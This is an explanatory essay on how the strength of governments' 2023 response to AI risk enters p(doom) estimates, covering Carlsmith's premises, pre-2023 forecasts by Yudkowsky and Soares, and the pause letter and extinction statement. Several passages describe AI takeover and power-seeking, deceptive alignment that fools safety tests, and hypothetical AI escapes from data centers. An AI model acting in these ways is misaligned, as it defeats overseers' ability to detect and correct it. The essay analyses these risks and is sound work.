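# Surprise at the strength of the 2023 government response to AI risk

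## How does the response of governments enter an estimate of AI risk?

In 2023, governments began to treat catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence as a policy issue, sooner and more seriously than many researchers who study that danger had expected. Some of those researchers then lowered their estimates of the risk, while others kept theirs the same or raised them. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing what goes into such an estimate and where government action enters it.

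In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone with an internet connection. It introduced the general public to large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023.

### What a p(doom) figure measures

People who work on AI risk often summarize their view as a "p(doom)", the probability they give that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and reached newspapers in 2023. It is a subjective probability, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

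Two people's figures are often not comparable, and even one person's can look contradictory. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists answers to several related questions from Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He puts AI takeover at 22%. He puts the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI (powerful enough to make human labor obsolete) at 20%, of which 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gives 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years, which includes the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for other deaths, and 15 for futures that go wrong in some other way. Any of these three figures could be reported as his p(doom). Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* took its headline number from a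 podcast on which Christiano had said "10-20 percent" for a takeover with many or most humans dead.

Differences in dates make the estimates as hard to compare as differences in definitions do. Christiano's two estimates with a ten-year limit count from when powerful AI exists, so they assume that someone builds it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates a risk of about 5% by 2070. That figure is low partly because it includes a 35% chance that the relevant systems will not be feasible by then. If they are assumed to be feasible, the estimate rises to about 8%. Carlsmith's estimate is also narrower, because it covers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions and leaves out people who use AI to do harm.

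Some people estimate the risk by assuming that society carries on much as it does now, while others already allow for the laws, treaties and public alarm they expect. This difference is less visible than others, but it matters most for the events of 2023. A new law cannot change the first kind of estimate, and it should change the second only if the law is better or worse than the person making the estimate had expected.

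### Three factors

A risk estimate of the kind at issue here has three parts:

P(catastrophe by a given date) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(it is dangerously misaligned, given that) × P(society fails to prevent or correct the harm, given both)

The probability of advanced AI by the date reflects a person's timelines, meaning when they expect AI to match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. The probability of dangerous misalignment reflects alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make a highly capable system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The remaining probability is that the societal response fails, so a better response lowers it. The societal response includes the actions of governments, companies, scientists and the public.

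An estimate must avoid counting the same government action twice, because government actions can affect different terms in the product. If a state forces developers to test their models and withhold the ones that fail, it lowers the probability that society fails. If it pays for research that makes alignment easier, it lowers the probability of misalignment. An enforced moratorium on training first lowers the probability that advanced AI exists by the date. "Government response" is therefore a somewhat crude label for one term, although most of the argument about 2023 concerns that term. The formula also leaves out wars and terrorism, for which Christiano reserved his 9 points.

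### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a longer chain of premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities in order shows how much risk is left at each step.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would get them | 65% | 65% |
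| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
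| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith accounts for the failure to correct mainly in premise 5. He uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power and stop it from getting or keeping any. This is easy when a laboratory sees that its model has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. A bad incident could also set off a wider reaction, including product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he cites the retreat from nuclear power after well-known accidents as a precedent. He therefore does not treat disempowerment as certain even after a trillion dollars of damage.

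He has several reasons for leaving the chance of failure as high as 40%. Safe methods may cost more than risky ones, so a cautious developer falls behind a reckless one unless somebody coordinates them. Warning shots, his term for misbehavior in systems still weak enough to control, may prompt repairs that treat only the symptom. For example, a model penalized for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at foreseeing which attempts at misbehavior would fail, so warning shots could become rarer even if the problem remains.

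Society's response also affects the earlier premises. Under premise 3, he expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. Under premise 4, he gives a 35% chance of avoiding a trillion-dollar failure, largely because he hopes people will have responded properly to earlier warning shots. Someone impressed by how governments responded in 2023 would therefore have three estimates to revise. For example, lowering premise 3 from 40% to 35%, premise 4 from 65% to 55% and premise 5 from 40% to 30% reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.9%. Lowering premise 5 alone reduces it only to 3.9%.

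The government response can be easy to overlook because its effects are spread across several premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto claims about timelines, situational awareness (whether a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training), misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe. None of these claims is specifically about what governments do, so a reader with news about governments has to account for it under disempowerment or adjust several estimates at once.

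Carlsmith worried that a long chain of premises might lower the estimate, since people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. In an appendix he tried a version with three premises: 65% that the systems are feasible, 35% that aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, and 20% that misaligned systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. These premises closely match the three factors, though his 20% also covers the possibility that the systems never make a serious bid for power. In any case, he did not think in 2021 that society would be entirely helpless. He also held the numbers loosely. Low and high guesses for the premises moved his total between about 1% and 40%, and by May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, he had raised his estimate to above 10%.

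### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, not any real researcher's estimates. They describe someone thinking about a fixed date, some decades away, before and after the spring of 2023.

| | Advanced AI by the date | Dangerously misaligned | Society fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| After GPT-4 and the first government reaction | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

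This person now gives society a 40% chance of success, up from 20%. Their total risk estimate has still risen by one percentage point, because GPT-4 also led them to expect advanced AI sooner. The change in timelines multiplies the risk by 1.4 and the improved response multiplies it by 0.75, for a combined factor of 1.05. Without the improved response, the total would have been 28%.

Suppose this person tells a friend only "I was at 20% and I'm at 21%". The friend will probably conclude, wrongly, that little happened or that governments made no difference. If timelines had not changed, the same improvement would have lowered the total to 15%, and the friend would have heard that governments had made the world safer, even though the person's opinion of governments would be the same. To learn what someone thought of the 2023 response, we need their estimate of each factor, or at least of how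 likely society is to fail if misaligned AI arrives.

The change in the estimate also depends on the choice of date. Someone who asks how great the risk will be once advanced AI exists, whenever that is, has in effect set the timelines factor to 1. The same change in the response then lowers their estimate from 0.40 to 0.30, and shorter timelines can raise it again only by making misalignment or a failed response more likely. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened in 2023 and still report changes in opposite directions.

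A total can also rise without bad news about alignment or governments. In a 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change over time, Carlsmith pointed out that someone who faces a small risk conditional on something likely but uncertain may expect to become more worried before becoming less so. The person in the first row of the table is close to this position. If advanced AI arrives on schedule and nothing else changes, their estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.40. If the date passes without it, the estimate for that date falls to zero. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the average is still 0.20. Carlsmith added that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will later double.

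### Why the factors move together

The three factors can be multiplied even when they depend on one another, provided that each probability is conditional on the previous ones. Because of that dependence, it is a mistake to change one factor without checking whether the others should change too.

The most obvious connection is that shorter timelines give governments less time to respond. A legislature needs time to pass a law, and an agency needs time to hire people who understand the technology. Carlsmith likewise argues that rapid growth in capabilities gives the world less time to learn from failures and put corrective measures in place.

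The table can be used to show how shorter timelines reduce the benefit of a better response. We can split the 0.7 in its second row into 0.35 for an early arrival, where society fails with probability 0.7, and 0.35 for a late one, where it fails with probability 0.5. The average probability of failure is still 0.6. If new evidence then moves 0.2 from late to early, the chance of advanced AI by the date is still 0.7 and no government has responded any worse, but the probability that society fails rises to about 0.66 and the total to 0.23.

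Alignment difficulty and the response are connected too, and I think this connection is the easier one to forget.

The probability that society fails applies only to worlds in which dangerous misalignment has already happened, and those are disproportionately worlds in which alignment is hard. A government may require safety tests that catch nearly every crude fault but miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and tests while having other aims. Someone who judges the tests by their record on crude faults will give the government too much credit in the worlds where misalignment has happened. Carlsmith warns that his own method invites this kind of error, because people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

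The release of GPT-4 in 2023 led people to expect advanced AI sooner, and it also helped prompt governments to respond to AI risk. The first effect raises a risk estimate and the second lowers it, so the two tended to partly cancel out. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith described seeing people who had not worried about AI become much more worried after trying a new model. He also noted that the world's sympathy towards such concerns had surprised some pessimists and made them marginally more optimistic.

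Bio Anchors, the best-known forecasting model of the period, has no variable for government action such as a licensing law or a treaty. The 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy uses quantities from biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. It then uses hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and the growth of spending to project when somebody will be able and willing to pay for that much. Criticizing the model for leaving out government action is only partly fair, because it forecasts timelines and does not estimate the risk of catastrophe. The omission becomes serious when someone combines its dates with a view about alignment to produce a p(doom).

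Some informal models did include the world's attention. Carlsmith recalled building a simple timelines model with a colleague a few years earlier, with a "wake-up" point at which the world realizes what is happening with AI and starts to take it seriously. He thought 2023 looked much like that point, though the world still had far more waking up to do. But attention can also intensify competition. He noted that in the same months Google went into a "Code Red" over AI and Microsoft's chief executive announced that a race had begun.

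## What did AI risk researchers expect governments to do before 2023?

Several of the most influential writers on AI risk thought that governments would notice the danger too late or respond to it badly. Others argued, well before ChatGPT, that societies usually react strongly to a danger once they can see it. Much of this argument took place in online essays and their comments, especially on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many safety researchers post. Few people on either side gave probabilities.

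### Yudkowsky's predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* (2013), he criticized people with unpopular causes for often expecting some event W to convince everyone of a proposition X, and so lead them to endorse a further view Y and then support a policy Z. Yudkowsky thought that W would convince only a few more young scientists of X, and that many of them would still not endorse Y. He expected politicians to cite W to support policies they already favored, and nobody in power to consider Z.

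One of his examples was AI, where he predicted that the public would see no difference between new breakthroughs and old ones, such as Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess. He expected people to worry about unemployment, as Keynes had in 1930, and some to use that worry to argue for a basic income they already wanted. He expected the group concerned about the safety of superhuman AI to stay tiny.

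Yudkowsky's evidence came from monetary policy. The Federal Reserve had greatly expanded the money supply, and some commentators had predicted hyperinflation. Inflation instead stayed below its trend, but members of Congress kept questioning the Fed's chairman about inflation. Yudkowsky considered this a much clearer issue than AI, so he expected politicians to learn even less from events in AI.

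Commenters offered counterexamples. One pointed out that a single short hop by the Wright brothers had persuaded people that powered flight was possible, and that military planners had built new doctrines around the tank even though the first tanks were slow and unreliable. Another warned that people remember such cases because they made the news, and forget the breakthroughs that everyone ignored. A third expected AI researchers, and the elites who listen to them, to see human-level AI coming and try in good faith to deal with it. This commenter argued that experts in the relevant field had foreseen nearly every technology with a large economic impact, and gave AI about a 10% chance of being an exception. Someone defending Yudkowsky replied that foreseeing the economic effects of AI is different from foreseeing a sudden jump to superhuman ability, or from choosing policies suited to one.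 On that view, a government could regulate AI energetically because of its effect on jobs and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not react. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Everyone tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees only calm people. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody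 looks foolish by leaving.

Yudkowsky predicted that only a working AGI would serve as such an alarm. After any impressive result, people can say the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when Deep Blue won at chess. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge when it will happen. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky therefore expected that even in the last years or months before AGI arrived, leading researchers would still disagree about whether it was near.

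He expected little of governments because of what he called the "law of continued failure". He argued that a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers stored as plain text will not start acting competently after thieves obtain a hundred million of them, because a competent country would never have chosen that system. Likewise, authorities who respond foolishly to a danger thirty years away will probably do the same when it may be five years away. He thought that any general panic about AI would come by coincidence, perhaps after a Hollywood film, and would focus on relatively trivial dangers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted the essay with its closing warning that people who wait for agreement will act too late to help much, or not until the matter is essentially over.

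The essay is less clear as a forecast about legislation. Yudkowsky was mainly addressing people who wanted to delay alignment work until AGI looked close, and he allowed that the future might surprise him. A legislature can also pass a law without general agreement that AGI is near. Competent early regulation would count against his law of continued failure, but it would not show that a fire alarm had sounded.

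### Forgotten incidents and the lesson of Covid-19

A different reason for pessimism was that people might notice AI incidents and quickly lose interest. *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes what Marius Hobbhahn would expect under a particular set of timelines. Somebody uses an AI model to design a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to escape from its data center after trying to start a cult to free it. A medical model breaks into a large computing cluster and contacts members of the public about an unspecified experiment. People are concerned, but they forget each incident as quickly as an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam. Hobbhahn's reason was that the audience for news and the incentives around it had not changed, even though AI had.

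The philosopher Stefan Schubert found this implausible. An oil spill is a familiar kind of accident and gives people little reason to expect many more. He thought that harm from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes much more powerful every year would make people worry about what comes next. Hobbhahn added a note in April 2023 saying that his timelines had been too long and that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s would probably happen sooner. The note did not revise his forecast of how people would react.

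In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, used the response to the pandemic as evidence of how governments would handle AI. In early 2021, he had advised people who wanted governments to handle AI well to practice on pandemics. His test was whether they could get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or transmissible in order to study them. He reasoned that if activists could not get this ban after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they would not get governments to coordinate on AI.

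He considered the pandemic case far easier than the AI case. The dangerous research often depends on public money, and he thought its main support came from a handful of scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet he judged that by late 2022 activists had achieved "approximately nothing" on pandemics. Governments were still funding the dangerous research and putting no serious money into measures that might help.

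Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might go well with only small and imprecise government action, which he said he did not really understand. The second was that governments might listen mainly to senior advisers, and the people giving good advice were still too junior. He had some sympathy with the second, but asked why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

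Commenters objected that Soares was relying on a single case. They listed cases of strong government action, sometimes taken before any disaster: the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, the tracking of asteroids, and the American program to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One argued that the response to a threat depends partly on whether it affects decision-makers personally and whether workable options already exist. Another had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and had found it easy to have influence. A defender answered that AGI is a harder problem than any of those, so a plan that relies on governments needs them to perform better than any government ever has.

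That defense makes his pessimism depend on how hard alignment is, as well as on how governments behave. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard could accept everything Soares reported about Covid-19 and still expect ordinary regulation to help. Covid-19 was also an imperfect test case, because nobody had established that laboratory research caused the pandemic. Officials had seen how much harm a pandemic does, but they had no proof that this research could start one. Some pessimists also argued that a warning shot might do harm by convincing people that AI is powerful and that they should invest more in it.

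### Arguments for expecting a stronger reaction

Schubert had argued the opposite since 2016, when he wrote about what he called "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to assume that humanity will fail to act as a large danger approaches. A forecaster with this bias imagines the technology changing year by year while people behave as they do today, and so leaves out the laws, protests and research that the growing danger would provoke.

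Sammy Martin made a similar argument in 2020, during the pandemic, and suggested that it might extend to AI. He called the pattern "Morituri Nolumus Mori", Latin for roughly "we who are about to die do not want to die". In his view, people who forecast crises tend to underrate how strongly societies react to them. Martin and Soares could draw different lessons from the same pandemic because Martin was concerned with how strongly societies react to a crisis, for example by locking down whole cities, and Soares with whether governments then adopted a particular preventive policy, in this case a change to the research rules.

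Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had left MIRI around 2017, said he had found for years that ordinary people were quite able to understand the risk. He had suggested that an AI company could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would help bring in regulation. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked how that would lead governments to jointly stop dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research. Forum readers voted strongly in favor of Wentworth's reply.

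Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, made the most detailed case for taking an AI slowdown seriously in December 2022. She complained that people who would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic. She pointed to valuable technologies that societies had held back over safety or ethics, and to others that had moved slowly for much smaller reasons. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If economic forces were often that weak, she argued, people had more choice about technology than the pessimists assumed.

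Grace also questioned the belief that competition would make restraint impossible. She used a simple game in which two sides each choose whether to build. A side loses one unit by building, and takes ten from the other if it builds alone. She compared this arms race with a game in which everything is destroyed if either side builds, and with one in which that happens half the time. Her rules give the following average payoffs to one side.

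| Choices | Arms race | Building always fatal | Building fatal half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this side builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%, which includes the case where building is always fatal. Between those figures, such as when building is fatal half the time, each side should do what it expects the other to do, so two sides that trust each other's restraint have no reason to break it. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. She was arguing that the actual situation might not be an arms race, and that governments which understood the danger might want to hold back for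 selfish reasons. But the game assumes that both sides know the odds, and a government that wrongly thinks the risk is 5% will still build.

She did not think regulators would need to understand AI well to slow it down, because clumsy rules often slow industries down. She thought slowing AI was probably a good idea but could be persuaded otherwise, and she mainly wanted people to stop rejecting it without thinking. She was arguing that a strong response was possible, not predicting that one would come.

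### Reasons for the low expectations

People looking back in late 2023 offered several explanations for the pessimism. One was that many people who worried about AI lived around San Francisco and held libertarian views, so they expected little from the state. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who by then was arguing that society would regulate AI without much special prompting, did not think this explained it. He shared some of that background, and it had led him to expect governments to regulate any frightening new technology, though often badly. Distrust of government alone therefore does not explain why people expected no laws.

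Some researchers had also treated AI risk as a purely technical problem. On that view, political work looks like a distraction from discovering how to build a safe system. An old LessWrong norm against discussing politics may have strengthened this habit, though the essay behind the norm had warned only that politics is a bad subject for learning to think clearly. But by 2022 there was also a field of AI governance, whose members worked on the assumption that outsiders could recognize the risk and help.

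Others thought that people outside the field could learn to fear AI but would then do the wrong thing. A commenter on Grace's essay gave the example of OpenAI, whose founders had worried about AI and at first hoped to reduce the danger by making the technology available to everyone. These pessimists would not have been surprised by public attention, and would have wanted to see what it led people to do.

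Martin thought researchers had misinterpreted governments' inaction. To someone who believed in 2021 that AI would obviously transform the world within decades, it looked like proof that governments were incapable of acting. Martin compared this to the fundamental attribution error, in which we explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. On Martin's account, officials had not yet seen or understood the evidence that seemed obvious to researchers. A commenter on Grace's essay had already offered some support for this. The commenter recalled that President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, and had concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. The same commenter thought governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on safety research if scientists and policymakers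 came to see the risk as high.

On this account, governments' silence before 2022 was good evidence that nobody had convinced them yet, but it was little help in predicting what they would do once convinced.

### What did the "brain in a box" predict?

The strongest reason to ignore governments was the belief in a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to being able to overpower humanity. If nobody outside a small team sees anything alarming until the last few weeks, even a competent state has no chance to respond. Yudkowsky described such a case in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, borrowing the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement." In his scenario, a small programming team combines deep new insights of its own with published ones and works out of sight until its AI can reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion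 follows, which he expected to take weeks or hours.

In November 2023, Barnett argued that this scenario, taken literally, had become very unlikely. He read Yudkowsky as predicting that AI would have no large effects on the world until just before the end, which would have left society with nothing to regulate. By then, companies worth around $100 billion were building AI in public, with tens of billions of dollars in investment.

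Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, found this summary misleading. He thought the debate had been about whether AGI needs one or two major insights or a long series of smaller improvements. Yudkowsky had explicitly separated the question of how powerful a single system could become from who would build it and whether rival teams would share their ideas. Habryka accepted that events had counted somewhat against Yudkowsky's picture, but he denied that it had included a forecast about competition or about how gradual progress would be before the explosion. Another participant still thought the final takeoff would most likely take months, with weeks the next most likely, and called that a mild win for Yudkowsky. One gave about a 15% chance that hobbyists or a small team would build AGI after all, because much more efficient algorithms might exist.

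Barnett replied that Habryka had misdescribed Hanson's side of the debate. Hanson had said that a mind needs a great deal of knowledge and many routines, not just a few insights about design. Barnett thought that systems trained on huge amounts of data fitted this view better than Yudkowsky's, though he agreed that other parts of Hanson's forecast looked wrong in hindsight.

On Habryka's reading, the brain in a box was not a claim about what the world would see before the takeoff, so it gave no reason to think that governments would see nothing. Years of visible progress could lead to laws, agencies and treaties, and a rapid takeoff might still follow. A pessimist would then have to argue that those measures would fail, which is a different claim from saying that there would be no time to adopt them.

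### Forecast or unstated premise?

Barnett called the general outlook the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" and said that it was usually implicit. The texts mostly support him. In Hobbhahn's scenario, for example, public indifference is part of the background to the technology's development. Yudkowsky's 2013 post is a clear exception, because he said how he expected the public, scientists and politicians to act as AI improved. But the post gave no dates or probabilities, and it is hard to say how much the "tiny" group of concerned people would have to grow to prove him wrong. Soares also stated his view openly, but only as a claim about what would follow a warning shot, so it doesn't cover governments that acted before any disaster.

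*Preparing for a warning shot*, a later essay, says that early AI safety work, especially by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, assumed there would be no meaningful warning before catastrophe. People who assumed this had little reason to forecast how governments would respond to a warning, which may be why so few did.

The few numerical forecasts from the period were about narrower questions. One comment on Soares's post cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Another comment suggested perhaps a 10% chance of getting a government to behave sanely about AGI. Carlsmith was more hopeful, giving a 40% chance that correction would fail. In late 2023, people said the government response was in the 98th or 99th percentile of what they would once have expected, but most of them had never written down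 a forecast and were reconstructing one afterwards.

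## What did governments do about AI risk in 2023?

Governments responded to AI risk in 2023 mostly with speeches, voluntary agreements and new bodies to test AI models. The main exception was a US executive order that required companies to report on their largest models. Officials in Washington and London took the danger far more seriously in November than they had in March, but neither government gained a new power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model.

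### The call for a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. It is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

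The letter expressed the danger as a series of questions, including whether humans should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Other questions concerned propaganda and the automation of jobs. The letter itself does not use the word "extinction", but its footnotes cite Carlsmith's report and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which both discuss the possibility.

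The signatories wanted a six-month delay mainly so that laboratories and independent experts could write shared safety rules, with outside experts to audit compliance. The delay itself would barely have changed anyone's timelines. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of very capable models and large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Some of these ideas became policy within the year. The American government began to track large models and computing clusters, and the British government put public money into safety testing. Neither introduced new liability rules for AI developers.

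The letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research as precedents for a pause. Gain-of-function research is a surprising choice, since Soares had used the failure to ban it as his main evidence that governments would not control AI. Both uses have some basis, because the American government suspended funding for some of this research in 2014 but lifted the suspension in 2017.

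On March 29, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune also noted that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. The letter later passed 31,000 signatures, but no government imposed the moratorium.

The White House showed little interest at first. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* describes a briefing at which the network's correspondent Peter Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. She did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI. She replied that its existing Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 document about matters such as discrimination and privacy, directly addressed a number of the challenges in the letter. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI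 development means* (Asher, 2023) reports that she laughed when Doocy asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Britain's first AI policy of the year was also modest. At the end of March, the government published a white paper that left the regulation of AI to existing regulators in each industry and created no new one. The regulators were to consider principles such as safety, transparency and fairness.

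### The scientists' warnings and the Senate hearing

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and both had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Their warnings mattered because officials rely on eminent scientists to tell them which dangers to take seriously. By the spring of 2023, a president who asked scientists about AI risk, as Obama had, would have heard a more worried answer from both men.

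Hinton left Google to speak more freely. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him telling a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI systems might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He expected such systems to be skilled at manipulation because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He said they would not need to control machinery directly if they could persuade people to do it. He was not sure there was a solution.

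Bengio had signed the pause letter, as Mila, the AI institute he founded in Quebec, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. But the main concerns he described to the Associated Press were about people using AI to destabilize democracies, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. A government could act on all of these without accepting that an AI system might take control for itself.

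On May 4, President Biden joined part of a White House meeting with AI executives and wrote that "to seize its opportunities, we must first mitigate its risks". Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* reports that leading developers agreed to let thousands of people evaluate their models in public against guidelines the government had issued in 2022. The White House also promised draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Biden referred to people's "rights and safety", a phrase that could include catastrophic risks but doesn't necessarily.

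On May 16, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own worst fear.

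That exchange fits Yudkowsky's 2013 prediction that people would respond to progress in AI by worrying about unemployment. The rest of the hearing fits it less well, because the head of the leading company asked Congress for strict regulation and several senators were open to it. But Congress did not pass a licensing law in 2023.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on May 30. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

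Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of the three companies usually considered the leading AI laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Meta's leaders did not sign. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction' like pandemics*, counted 350 signatories on the day of publication.

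The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short because, according to its introduction, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The organizers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" that many experts shared these concerns. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a fire alarm also creates common knowledge. After May 30, an official who raised the risk of extinction could point to hundreds of well-known people who had already done so in public.

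But the statement was not quite the alarm that Yudkowsky had described. He had written about agreement that AGI was close, while the signatories gave no date, probability or policy. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could sign it as readily as someone at 50%, and the head of an AI company could sign without promising to slow down. This made it possible to gather so many important names, but it also let politicians endorse the statement and then choose almost any policy.

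Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release, saying the world should put as much effort into reducing the risk from AI as it had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. He argued that institutions should be ready before the danger arrived, pointing out that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

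### How officials took up the statement

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had been discussing extreme risks before the statement appeared. On May 24, he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), their joint account of the meeting, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The executives described voluntary safety measures and agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with initial funding of £100 million.

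When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters he wanted people to feel reassured. He had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan and planned to raise it with Biden in Washington. On June 7 he was still trying to acknowledge the warning without "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023).

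The American government next asked AI companies for promises, and on July 21 it announced that seven had made voluntary commitments on the safety of their products before release. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) names four of the companies, and OpenAI was another. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* grouped the promises under safety, security and trust. Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking them. Meta took part even though its leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

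Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further and read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on September 13 (von der Leyen, 2023). She said that AI was developing faster than even its developers had expected, and that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly. She proposed an international panel of scientists, companies and independent experts to report on AI's risks and benefits, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

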